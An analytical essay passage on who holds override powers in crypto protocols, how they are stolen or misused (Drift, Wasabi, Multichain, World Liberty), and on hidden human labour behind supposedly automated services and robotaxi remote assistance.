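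The data support only half of the prediction. They show no sign that narrow overrides save less money, but the researchers did not measure harm to bystanders. The researchers used the breadth of an override as a stand-in for that harm, which assumes that narrower overrides do less harm instead of testing it. Freezing a single account that thousands of people rely on could do more harm than pausing a small protocol.

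### What a delay costs

In Elem and Talmon's formula for expected cost, the loss from an attack is the time needed to contain it multiplied by the damage per unit of time.

Suppose a protocol holds $100 million and has a 10% chance each year of an attack that takes $100,000 a minute. Leaving aside the standing cost and the disruption, the expected losses are:

| Who decides | Time | Loss in an attack, by the formula | Loss in an attack, capped | Expected yearly loss, capped |
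|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 30 minutes | $3 million | $3 million | $0.3 million |
| Delegated body | 75 minutes | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | $0.75 million |
| Vote | 3 days | $432 million | $100 million | $10 million |

The published formula doesn't cap losses, so in the last row the thief takes more than four times what the protocol holds, and the expected yearly loss is $43.2 million. Capping "time × damage" at the money at risk fixes this. Bundi limits simulated losses similarly, because one event cannot take more than one protocol holds.

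The cap also changes the advice on voting times. This attack empties the protocol after 1,000 minutes (16 hours and 40 minutes), so a vote that takes longer saves nothing unless the stolen money can still be recovered. Without the cap, the formula would make it look worthwhile to shorten a three-week vote to three days, even though the loss would be the same.

Assuming a steady loss per minute is a simplification. Zhou and colleagues found that in 56% of attacks the thief deployed the attacking contract in one transaction and first used it in a later one, which gave defenders a chance to spot it. In the other 44%, defenders had no such warning. If the theft takes a single transaction, responding within 30 minutes can have the same result as responding after three days.

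### The cost of holding the power

In the example, keyholders save $450,000 a year compared with a delegated body. They are the better choice only if users' greater distrust of them costs less than that. Elem and Talmon estimate this standing cost as:

standing cost = market value × discount × (1 − average sentiment)

The discount is the fraction of its market value that the protocol loses because the override exists, and sentiment runs from −1 to +1. If the protocol's tokens are worth $200 million and people feel neutral about the override, an extra discount of 0.225% would cancel the keyholders' advantage. That effect is too small to observe in a token's price, which may move by more within an hour. The discount is also a one-time fall in value, whereas the expected loss recurs every year, so a designer has to convert one into the other before comparing them.

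The authors accept that designers cannot estimate these costs with much confidence and recommend the formula as a tool for structured thinking. It is useful for that because it makes designers state how much distrust an override would have to cause before it stopped being worthwhile. The authors also argue that delegated bodies are the best compromise, but the formula cannot show this because the answer depends on a discount that the designer has to guess.

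The sentiment score adds little evidence. The researchers used VADER, a program that scores text using a list of positive and negative words. They report an average of +0.028 across 271 posts, which they take as a sign that communities tend to accept interventions. Only 123 of the posts were about seven specific incidents, and the other 148 came from three general discussions on Twitter. The average also weights these ten groups equally, so three posts about Gnosis count as much as 50 posts about emergency pauses. Weighting every post equally reduces the score to +0.007.

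A word list can also count praise for an override as negative, because someone who thanks a multisig for stopping an attack and returning stolen money uses words like "attack" and "stolen". And people who distrusted the override enough to stay away may never have posted. The forum post reports that the data confirmed all three of the model's predictions, including one that favourable sentiment lowers the standing cost. But the researchers built that link into their definition of the cost and never measured the cost separately, so the data could not have contradicted that prediction.

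### Do losses follow a power law?

Elem and Talmon also report that losses follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.33. Under a power law, the chance of a loss above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size, so very large losses are far more common than under a bell curve. They cite as support a p-value below 0.001 from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve.

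In many experiments a low p-value helps the researcher, because it counts against a rival explanation. In a goodness-of-fit test, the power law is the explanation on trial. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out the procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007):

1. Fit a power law to the real data and measure the gap between them.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted curve.
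3. Fit a new power law to each artificial set and measure its gap in the same way.
4. Count the share of artificial sets with a larger gap than the real data. This share is the p-value.

They reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. A value below 0.001 would mean that fewer than one artificial set in a thousand fitted as badly as the real losses. If Elem and Talmon used this kind of test, their result is strong evidence against the power law they say it confirms.

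They also write in their slides that an exponent between 1 and 2 implies a finite average loss but an infinite variance. That is right if the exponent describes the chance of exceeding a given loss. But Clauset and his co-authors use the exponent to describe the density, which is the relative frequency of losses near a given size. Under that definition, an exponent of 1.33 would make even the average loss infinite.

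Designers can conclude that most of an override's value comes from its use in a few very large thefts, so its average performance in small ones matters less. Fewer than 50 attacks account for about 80% of the eligible losses. Bundi's separate data are similarly skewed, with a median loss of $0.5 million, an average of $8.79 million and a largest loss of $624 million. The conclusion doesn't require losses to follow a power law. Bundi also tested two heavy-tailed curves against the 20 largest losses from bridges and could not tell which fitted better.

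### Uses that nobody counts

Because the researchers started from known attacks, their figures leave out most ordinary uses of override powers, including routine upgrades, and most freezes that follow no attack. In January 2026, for example, Tether froze $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

Newer surveys of layer 2s also don't show how often operators use their override powers. In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) found that in July 2025 the operators of 111 of 129 projects (86%) could upgrade the contracts instantly, without giving users a window to exit. They also collected 32 incidents from June 2022 to August 2025. In 19 of these, the sequencer, which puts a layer 2's transactions in order, stopped or performed badly. The rest were problems with bridges or withdrawals, security flaws, and failures to include users' transactions.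 None of these categories records the use of an upgrade, and an emergency upgrade that quietly repaired a flaw would not be counted as an incident.

Other uses leave no public record. A team may pause a contract for ten minutes without announcing it, or fail to stop a theft and never mention that it tried. An override can also have an effect without being used, because a thief may return money or choose a different target if a freeze seems likely. Elem and Talmon leave negotiation out of their model, even though it played the main part in recovering the money stolen from the lending protocol Euler in 2023.

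The $2.51 billion in savings is also a gross figure. A net figure would subtract any losses caused by stolen override keys. The Legitimate Intervention Framework attributes $2.85 billion in losses to stolen keys, but it doesn't separate override keys from the keys to ordinary accounts.

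## When override powers are stolen, misused or withheld

A net figure for overrides would also have to subtract harm that involves no stolen key. Overrides fail in four main ways:

- an outsider steals the power
- one person secretly holds it while the system claims that nobody does
- the rightful holder uses it in a way that others call an abuse
- the holder does not use it when it could have stopped a loss

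### Drift and the missing delay

Drift, the Solana exchange that lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026, had a five-member Security Council, and any two members could approve a change to the exchange's core settings. The attackers got two members to sign, so they did not need to break the code or copy anyone's key.

According to Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol*, the attackers prepared for about six months. They invented identities and met Drift contributors in several countries. BlockSec (2026) concluded that phishing or misleading requests led the two members to approve transactions they did not understand.

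A signed transaction on Solana normally expires after about 90 seconds. The attackers used a feature that keeps a transaction valid indefinitely, so they could collect approvals first and choose when to use them. Nexus Mutual dates the signing to months before the theft, but the timeline from Range, a security company, suggests days. The accounts that made the long-lived approvals possible were created on 23 March.

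On 27 March, Drift moved to a new council because a member had changed. The old arrangement had a timelock, typically 24 to 72 hours according to Range, and the new one had none. Five days later, the attackers took over the admin role. They deposited hundreds of millions of units of a token at an artificial price of $1 and made 31 withdrawals of real assets against it in 12 minutes, according to Halborn (2026).

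Blocking a transaction would have required four of Drift's five members to refuse. Four refusals also block a transaction on Arbitrum's council, but an attacker there needs nine signatures instead of two. A higher threshold would have forced Drift's attackers to deceive more people. A 24-hour timelock would have given everyone else a day to notice that control of the exchange was about to change, although someone would still have had to be watching and able to cancel the change.

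Drift could be paused, but the pause came too late to stop the theft, which took 12 minutes. Drift's recovery plan (2026) values users' balances at prices from 16:06 UTC, before the attack began, and records the pause at 18:31, so the response took up to two hours and 26 minutes. Even the 30-minute response that Elem and Talmon found typical for keyholders would have been too slow.

Most reports put the loss at $285 million, but an itemized list from Drift comes to $295.7 million. Only about $3.8 million remained in the exchange, apart from an untouched insurance fund of roughly $20 million. Drift plans to give victims one recovery token per dollar lost, redeemable once a recovery pool exceeds $5 million. Anyone who redeemed at that point would receive about 1.7 cents per dollar (5 ÷ 295.4) and give up the rest of their claim. Tether has committed up to $127.5 million, but $100 million of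 that is a credit facility linked to the exchange's revenue, so full repayment depends largely on whether traders return.

Drift (2026) reported on 3 June that the security company Mandiant had attributed the attack to UNC6862, a North Korean group. Nexus Mutual links the same attackers to the theft of $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending protocol, in October 2024. If the link is right, multisig signers elsewhere had a year and a half of warning about this group.

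Drift's plans for its relaunch address each weakness. Signers will use dedicated devices and check every transaction outside the program they use to sign it. Critical actions will have a timelock and trigger alerts, and long-lived approvals will no longer work. Drift will also reveal the signers' identities only to people who need to know them. That makes signers harder to target, but it prevents users from checking that different people hold the keys.

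### One key at Wasabi

Wasabi, a trading protocol, lost about $5 million at the end of the same month in an attack that took far less effort. Hypernative's *When the Deployer Key Is the Only Admin* (2026) found that a single private key held all of Wasabi's admin authority on three blockchains, with no second signer and no delay. Halborn (2026) lists a fourth chain. The attacker used the key to give admin rights to a malicious contract, which replaced the code behind Wasabi's existing addresses, and the funds were gone within two hours.

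Bankless (2026) described the Wasabi attack as similar to those on Drift and KelpDAO because all three exploited centralized points of control. The comparison is fair, but a second signer would have stopped a thief who had only Wasabi's key, whereas Drift already required two signatures and the attackers obtained both. Requiring more signatures protects better against a stolen key than against a convincing lie, because several signers may believe the same lie, while a delay helps against both.

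### Multichain's one-person network

Multichain ran a bridge that locked tokens on one blockchain and issued "wrapped" versions of them on another. Anyone who returned a wrapped token was supposed to get the original back, so the wrapped tokens had value only while the originals stayed locked.

The bridge protected the originals with multi-party computation (MPC), which divides a private key into shares on separate computers. If enough of the computers take part, they can sign together without any of them holding the whole key. According to the Fantom Foundation, which developed a blockchain connected to the bridge, Multichain promised in its user agreement that no one person could control the MPC nodes.

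Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May 2023. In a statement that July, the company said its MPC servers "were actually running under Zhaojun's personal cloud server account". Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the passage, and a repost on Binance (2023) has the same wording. No one else on the team could log in. When the team contacted the supposed node operators, it learned their access had been revoked.

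Dividing a key among several computers does not spread control if one person can log in to all of them. Nobody could have discovered this from the blockchain, because MPC produces one ordinary signature however many people take part. With an on-chain multisig, users can at least count the addresses that must sign. Multichain did not disclose its arrangement, which is the most serious of the four degrees of concealment, and the promise Fantom described made this worse than saying nothing.

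The secrecy continued after the arrest. Users noticed on 24 May that transfers were stuck, and on 30 May the team announced only that it could not contact Zhaojun. More than $127 million left the bridge on 7 July. The team disclosed the arrest a week later, 54 days after it happened. If users had known in May that the only person with access was in custody, they would have had strong reason to stop depositing, and those whose transfers still worked could have tried to withdraw their funds.

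It is still unclear who moved the money. Blockworks' *Multichain* reported that the company held Zhaojun and his sister responsible for the withdrawals. But by 7 July Zhaojun had been in custody for almost seven weeks and the police had his devices, so knowing who controlled the account is not enough to identify who used it. Fantom's chief executive, Michael Kong, at first dismissed the idea of an inside job but later told DL News that he could not rule one out.

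A ruling in Singapore gives little support to Kong's suspicions, although DL News suggested that it lent them weight. Multichain did not take part in the case, so Fantom won by default. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, the judge, Mohamed Faizal (2024), relied mainly on Fantom's version of the facts and expressly made no finding on whether its accusations were true. The judgment does record that Multichain had admitted in a public Twitter post that its chief executive had control. This supports the claim of sole control but does not show that an insider stole the money.

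Fantom's wrapped tokens were worth $61,829.70 the day before the transfer. By September they were worth $3,209.12, and only because some buyers hoped for a partial recovery. The court awarded Fantom the difference, $58,620.55, plus about $2.13 million for tokens it had lent to the bridge. Fantom still had to collect the money from a company that Fantom said no longer had significant assets.

### World Liberty Financial and Justin Sun

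World Liberty Financial, a crypto project linked to the Trump family, blacklisted an address belonging to Justin Sun in September 2025. Sun, who founded the blockchain Tron, had invested $45 million in the project and was one of its largest backers. Weiss (2025), in *Billionaire Justin Sun begs Trump-backed World Liberty Financial to unfreeze $100 million*, reported that the freeze covered more than $100 million of the project's token, WLFI. Nobody disputes that the project blocked the tokens, but there is disagreement over whether it was entitled to do so.

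World Liberty froze roughly 540 million tokens after about $9 million had gone to exchanges, according to Value the Markets' *World Liberty Financial Files Defamation Lawsuit Against TRON Founder Justin Sun*. The project says it acted after noticing suspicious transfers, and that Sun knew it had the right to freeze the tokens.

Sun sued World Liberty in federal court in California on 21 April 2026. Law360's *Sun et al v. World Liberty Financial LLC* (2026) summarizes the complaint as accusing the project of using "backdoor mechanisms" to hold the tokens hostage. According to Economides's *Billionaire Justin Sun Sues Trump-Backed “World Liberty Financial” Over Improprieties with Cryptoasset*, Sun also alleges that World Liberty attracted hundreds of millions of dollars through misrepresentations. World Liberty called the suit meritless.

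The Block's *Justin Sun sues World Liberty Financial over WLFI token freeze, governance exclusion* (2026) reports Sun's claim that the project froze his tokens and barred him from voting after he criticized a proposal about when holders could sell. If he criticized the proposal after the original freeze in September 2025, the criticism cannot explain that freeze, though it might explain why World Liberty refused to lift it.

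In May World Liberty sued Sun for defamation in Florida, accusing him of improper transfers, buying tokens on behalf of undisclosed people and betting on a fall in the token's price, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Linked World Liberty Sues Justin Sun for Defamation* (2026). In June it asked the California court to release it from Sun's case. After a hearing on 20 August, the judge kept Sun's personal claims in open court instead of sending them to private arbitration, Faridi (2026) reported in *Tron Founder Justin Sun Secures Procedural Victory To Keep Personal Claims Public*. The ruling did not decide whether the freeze was lawful.

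"Backdoor" and "right to freeze" could describe the same function. If the terms of sale clearly stated the power to freeze tokens, Sun bought his knowing the risk and can complain only about how World Liberty used that power. If the power was visible only in the code, his complaint about disclosure is stronger, although a professional investor would find it harder than most people to claim ignorance.

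Even a disclosed power can be misused. Elem and Talmon borrow some tests from the law on states of emergency, under which a government should use exceptional powers only as a last resort, with explicit legal authority, in proportion to the threat and for the purpose of ending it. They also warn that temporary powers tend to persist, citing the state of emergency that Israel has repeatedly renewed since 1948. By these standards, a short freeze while World Liberty investigated the transfers would be easier to defend than one that was still in dispute almost a year later.

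The freeze also affects control of the project, because WLFI is a voting token. Freezing a stablecoin deprives its owner of money, but an issuer that can freeze a voting token can also stop opponents from voting, which can change the result.

### Holders who did not act

The money stolen from Drift passed through USDC, a token whose issuer, Circle, could have frozen it. Halborn reported that most of the money crossed to Ethereum within hours, in transfers of hundreds of thousands or millions of USDC. Drift said Circle froze only three transfers, totalling about 3.36 million USDC, roughly 1% of the loss. By the time of the recovery plan, the attackers held about 130,259 ether, worth some $293 million, which no issuer can freeze.

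Circle's stated policy of freezing tokens only on official instructions protects innocent holders from hasty freezes, but theft victims bear the losses caused by the delay.

Drift later decided to replace USDC with Tether's USDT throughout its exchange. Tether was also offering most of the money for the recovery, so the switch was not necessarily a judgement on Circle.

A control on the Wormhole bridge held back slightly more money than Circle did. It delayed two transfers, worth about $5.3 million at the prices Drift used for its losses, until late July. A delay leaves open who owns the money, so it is easier to justify on weak evidence than a permanent freeze, but it helps only if someone obtains a court order before it ends.

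Some holders of override powers are unable to use them. Multichain's staff could not stop the transfers of 7 July because the only person with access to the servers was in custody. People usually criticize sole control because it lets one person do too much, but it also left nobody able to act once that person was gone. Other protocols leave an available pause function unused, as 36 of the victims in Zhou and colleagues' survey did for at least 48 hours.

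Automatic checks would remove the need for someone to decide in time. Elem and Talmon describe Phylax's Credible Layer, which lets a protocol define states that should never occur. The chain's sequencer simulates each transaction first and drops any that would produce such a state. Linea, a layer 2 network, adopted the system in January 2026. Elem and Talmon credit it with "zero false positives by construction", but that holds only relative to the rules as written, and a badly written rule would still block honest transactions. The power to withhold protection also moves to the sequencer's operator, who controls whether the checks run at all.

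Failures to act are hard to judge from outside. A freeze leaves a transaction that anyone can examine, but a council that decides against a freeze, or never discusses one, may leave no record. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the council refused on principle, feared a lawsuit or missed an alert.

### How much is lost through stolen powers

Totals for "compromised keys" or "access control" depend heavily on what they include. The Legitimate Intervention Framework's total of $2.85 billion covers ten years and stolen keys of every kind. Elem and Talmon's figure of about $10 billion for technical exploits is broader because it also includes bugs in code. They also cite an estimate of $88 billion for all losses from protocol failures, exploits and market manipulation.

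Four thefts from 2026, ranging from about $5 million at Wasabi to about $6.3 billion at Binance, show how far the definition can move a total:

| What counts | Cases | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider gains a protocol's override powers | Drift, Wasabi | about $301 million |
| Any failure of a centralized point of control, as Bankless groups them | the above and KelpDAO | about $593 million |
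| Thefts from companies that hold customers' money as well | the above and Binance | about $6.9 billion |

The first row comes closest to measuring losses from overrides, and it is a minimum because it contains only two cases. The last row is more than 20 times larger, but an exchange holds its customers' money directly, so a thief can rob it without using an override. Drift does not fit neatly into even the narrowest category, because its signers kept their keys and gave valid signatures. A strict count of stolen keys would therefore leave out one of the year's largest thefts of an override power.

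Bankless, citing DefiLlama, called April 2026 the worst month ever for hacks, though it can hardly have been the worst by amount stolen. The Bybit theft of February 2025 alone came to about $1.5 billion, more than twice the combined losses of Drift and KelpDAO.

All of these totals describe outside theft better than abuse by insiders. An insider who empties a contract uses the same valid signature as a thief who has stolen the key, so the blockchain shows which key signed but not who used it. The team that would normally report the theft may include the culprit, and it controls the server logs that could show who was responsible. Despite years of suspicion and a court judgment, it has not been established whether an outsider or an insider stole the $127 million transferred at Multichain.

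The rules for building datasets add to the problem. Elem and Talmon's main comparison leaves out frauds by a project's own team, which is sensible for studying rescues but removes many clear cases of insider abuse. Abuse that takes no money may not appear in loss totals. If the California court finds that World Liberty wrongly froze Sun's tokens, the freeze would still not belong in a database of thefts, because the tokens never left Sun's address.

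## People working behind services sold as automatic

When somebody uses an admin key, the blockchain records which key signed, but a customer of an ordinary app sees only the result. A company can therefore have people do the work and credit it to software without the customer noticing.

Some services sold as automatic use software for routine cases and pass hard ones to people. In others, people do nearly all the work behind an interface that looks automatic. Neither arrangement is dishonest in itself. A restaurant, for example, may not mind whether a person or software takes its orders, as long as they are right. But a company deceives its customers or investors if it denies that people are involved, or calls their help rare when it is routine.

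To tell an honest fallback from a false claim, an outsider needs to know how often people step in:

intervention rate = tasks in which a person acted ÷ all tasks

A company can fairly say that people handle unusual cases if staff help with 2% of the purchases made through its app, but not if they help with 98%. Companies seldom publish this percentage, and those that do can change it greatly by choosing what counts as human involvement.

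Hidden workers can carry out a customer's request without overriding anything, as when a contractor types in a shoe size. But the same contractor could also refuse or change the order, and customers who believe no person is involved have no reason to ask who has that power.

### Three cases brought by US authorities

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
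| Rari Capital | Pools that rebalanced "autonomously" | The system often needed a manual start (no rate given) | Court judgments in 2024 |
| Presto Automation | No intervention in more than 95% of orders | People entered every order, and later about 70% | Cease-and-desist order in 2025 |
| Nate | 93% to 97% success through automation | Automation rate of effectively zero | Founder pleaded not guilty |

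Rari Capital ran investment pools on Ethereum. It told customers who deposited crypto in its "Earn" pools that a system called the Yield Aggregator continuously moved their money to the lending services that paid best. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) alleged in its complaint that the system often failed to run until an employee started it by hand. The SEC also alleged that employees sometimes didn't do so promptly, and that in one example Rari did not rebalance the money until days after investors had deposited it.

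These manual starts hid the code's failures, since investors who saw their money move would assume that the system had worked unaided. They were not overrides, because the code followed its usual rules once started. Rari did have overrides in Fuse, its lending platform, which held at least $1 billion at its peak. The founders could shut Fuse down, replace its smart contracts and remove the rights of people who had created pools there.

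The SEC sued Rari and its three founders on 18 September 2024, and a federal court entered final judgments the next day. The defendants consented to the judgments without admitting or denying the allegations. The founders had to pay about $152,000 in total and may not serve as officers or directors of public companies for five years, according to the SEC's *Rari Capital, Inc.; Jai Bhavnani; Jack Lipstone; David Lucid* (2024). The case also covered unregistered sales and misleading figures for returns, so the penalties do not show how seriously the court took the claim of autonomy.

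Presto sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) explains that in the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders.

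Presto later disclosed an average non-intervention rate of 85%. At a restaurant with the first version, staff might step in for 15 of every 100 orders while remote workers entered all 100. The intervention rate would be 15% if only restaurant staff were counted, but 100% if remote workers were included. Presto's executives knew that the terms could mislead. One objected in January 2023 that "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans".

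Some of the rates Presto advertised came from another company's technology, installed at Presto's largest customer. Presto had not independently checked those figures and did not know in detail how much human help that system needed. A company that buys its AI from a supplier can therefore make a false claim about automation without knowing the true rate.

Presto explained the workers' role in filings from October to December 2023, after it learned of the SEC's investigation. Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine, noting that it had considered Presto's finances, cooperation and corrections. That month Presto (2025) announced the sale of its assets to a group of investors and became a private company. Presto has also offered a version called "Pure AI", which it described as passing orders directly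 to restaurant staff when the AI cannot complete them. This fallback is disclosed, and the restaurant can count the interventions because its own employees make them.

Nate's shopping app offered to complete purchases on any retail website with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million. In February 2020 an investor asked how often a human had to get involved. Saniger answered that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, or more than 99% for the customers and websites Nate was targeting. The SEC (2025) alleges that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

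That figure covers only part of Nate's history. From autumn 2021, simple programs called bots completed a significant share of purchases, but only on websites Nate had trained them for. Saniger had told investors that Nate did not use bots.

According to the SEC, investors could not discover the truth by testing the app. Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors whose later orders staff should complete promptly. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he also restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate and told people the rate was a trade secret.

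According to *The First Real Test*, a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Saniger allegedly still said that people completed purchases only in "edge cases" after a news article raised doubts in June 2022. He would have been acknowledging the human fallback while concealing how often Nate used it. A company can therefore disclose that people are involved and still mislead investors about how much of the work they do.

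Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him separately. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In mid-2026, Quinn Emanuel said both cases were still at an early stage, with a conference in the criminal case set for 5 November. It expected the case to be the first about false AI claims to go to trial rather than settle. A trial would test the government's evidence against Saniger, whereas Rari and Presto never challenged the evidence against them in court.

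### What a driverless car asks for

Driverless car companies openly employ people to help their vehicles from a distance. They call this remote assistance and distinguish it from remote driving. Motional, which develops robotaxis, described a typical case in a letter to the US senator Edward Markey, published in a collection with one from the trucking company Aurora (2026):

1. The car meets something its software cannot interpret with confidence, such as unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, and stops.
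2. It sends a request to a remote worker, with information about its surroundings and a proposed plan.
3. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area.
4. The software checks the road again and follows the suggestion only if it detects no danger.
5. If this does not solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to help in person.

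The software is driving in the sense that it steers, brakes and accelerates throughout, but the worker can still change where the car goes. May Mobility, another robotaxi company, wrote in its letter that workers can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", and such an approval is an override.

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) disputes this, citing an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board. The board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the safeguard can fail. A car can reject bad advice only if its software recognizes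 the danger, and it requests help when its software is unsure what it is seeing.

Some companies give remote workers more direct control. Waymo's Event Response Team can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane. Waymo said it had never done this outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

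Remote workers can drive Tesla's robotaxis at up to 10 mph, but can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*. In a letter quoted by Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*, Tesla called this the "final escalation maneuver" after other options have failed. It defended remote driving as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive. That is a reasonable safety argument, and the low speed limits the harm a mistake could do, but a person is still sometimes driving a car that Tesla presents as driving itself. At the time, most of Tesla's robotaxis also carried a safety driver in the front passenger seat, according to TechYes (2026).

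The opposite risk is that nobody answers a vehicle's request for help. Aurora wrote that its trucks can then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Other companies also said their vehicles stop safely if they lose the connection. Such a vehicle may be able to avoid a crash without a person's help but still need it to finish the trip.

### What the companies told the Senate

In questions sent on 3 February 2026, Markey asked how often remote sessions took place, per mile or per trip, and what share of them changed the vehicle's plan. Together, the two figures would give a useful intervention rate, but no company supplied them.

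| Company | Where remote workers are | What they can do | Answer on frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Advise | It "varies" |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest or approve plans | Confidential |
| Motional | Nevada | Suggest or approve plans, or sometimes direct a car to move or stop | Only the mix of requests |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited input | No figure |
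| Tesla | Texas and California | Drive at up to 10 mph | Left out the question |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Advise, or prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | Confidential |
| Zoox | United States | Advise | No figure |

Motional came closest to an answer, writing that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests its cars have become better at avoiding obstacles, but the share could fall even if total requests rose. Waymo said that improvements had "materially reduced" its requests per mile, according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*. Waymo gave no starting figure, so outsiders can't tell whether requests are now rare.

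Waymo was more open about staffing. About 70 workers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provide more than 400,000 rides and drive over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of its workers are in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. These figures limit how much attention each ride can receive:

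70 workers × 168 hours a week = 11,760 working hours

11,760 hours ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes per ride

The average ride therefore gets less than two minutes of a remote worker's time, even if the workers are never idle. That is too little for people to be secretly driving the whole fleet, but it could still allow frequent help. If a request takes 30 seconds, workers who were always busy could answer three or four per ride, while workers who were busy a tenth of the time would answer about one for every three rides. Both rates are consistent with everything Waymo published about its staffing, so these figures cannot replace the intervention rate.

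Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote workers overseas, and it requires them to hold a local driver's licence, not an American one. Markey's office argued that these workers may not know US road rules and that distance delays the signal. Waymo's median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad. The extra tenth of a second matters little to a stopped car waiting for advice, but it could matter to a moving one. The worker may take longer than that to respond. Markey asked about response times too, but the figures in his report mostly measure signal delay.

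The companies withheld the frequency of interventions. May Mobility argued that the figures change quickly, that companies measure them differently and that competitors could use them. Nuro wrote that publishing the requested details could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal confidential information. Aurora offered to brief Markey's staff in private.

Companies' figures on human assistance may not be comparable, because one company might count every request a car sends while another counts only those that a person answers. Waymo said that its cars resolve most requests before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. A count of requests would therefore greatly exaggerate its dependence on people. Companies could solve this by publishing separate counts of requests, human answers, changes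 of plan and cases of remote driving.

Security is a better reason to withhold a network's design than to withhold how many times people used the network in a month. Trade secrecy is harder to dismiss, because a competitor could use the figure to judge how mature the software is. But passengers and regulators want the figure for much the same reason. Nate's founder allegedly also cited trade secrecy to hide an automation rate of zero. That is not evidence that the car companies are hiding anything similar, but without seeing the number, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping it secret for a legitimate reason or to avoid embarrassment.

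Publishing intervention rates could also do harm. A company that wants a low rate might program its cars to send fewer requests for help, even when they should send one. Because a car that requests help twice as often as another may still be safer, readers would need crash and stoppage figures alongside the rate.

Markey's report describes remote assistance as largely unknown to the public before his investigation, but Aurora had discussed it publicly since 2019 and Waymo had published an explanation in 2024. When Waymo's safety chief told the Senate in February 2026 that some workers were in the Philippines, many outlets wrongly reported that people there were driving the cars, according to TechYes. A company that fears this reaction may be reluctant to give more detail, but a published rate of remote assistance would have made the mistake easier to correct.

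On 31 March Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced that he was working on a bill with standards for remote workers and reporting requirements. It said that the AV Safety Data Act, which he had introduced in January, would make companies report their vehicles' mileage and unplanned stoppages. The mileage could be used to calculate how often workers intervene per mile, but the stoppage data would leave out every request that a worker resolved before the car got stuck.

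### Chosen videos and protected accounts

On social platforms, software makes most decisions about what to show or remove, but employees can change some of them. Users rarely know when an employee has done so, just as they may not know when a chatbot's operator has changed its instructions.

TikTok presents its main feed as a response to each user's interests. Baker-White (2023) reported in the Forbes article *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* that staff could also "heat" a video, pushing it into people's feeds until it reached a chosen number of views. TikTok used heating to attract influencers and brands, and some employees misused it to promote their own accounts or those of people they knew.

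According to an internal TikTok document, heated videos accounted for 1% to 2% of all daily views. TikTok replied that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of videos in US feeds. It said it promoted videos to vary what people saw and introduce new creators, and that only a few US employees could approve promotion in the US. Both figures could be right, because one counts views and the other counts videos. If the figures covered the same place and period, a heated video would have received 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an average one (1% or 2% ÷ 0.002%). The share of views is a better measure of how much heating changed what people watched.

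In January 2026 a joint venture took responsibility for moderating TikTok's content in the United States and retraining its recommendation system there. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, keeps just under 20% of the venture. The change affected who has power over the American feed, but did not by itself give viewers a way to tell which videos staff had chosen to promote.

Meta's cross-check program protects some users' posts from removal. If the company's ordinary process finds that a post by a listed user breaks the rules, the post can stay up while other reviewers check it again. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All* (2021) reported that the program covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Meta, then called Facebook, had told the Oversight Board, which it funds to review its moderation, that cross-check affected only a "small number of decisions". It later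 admitted that it should not have said this.

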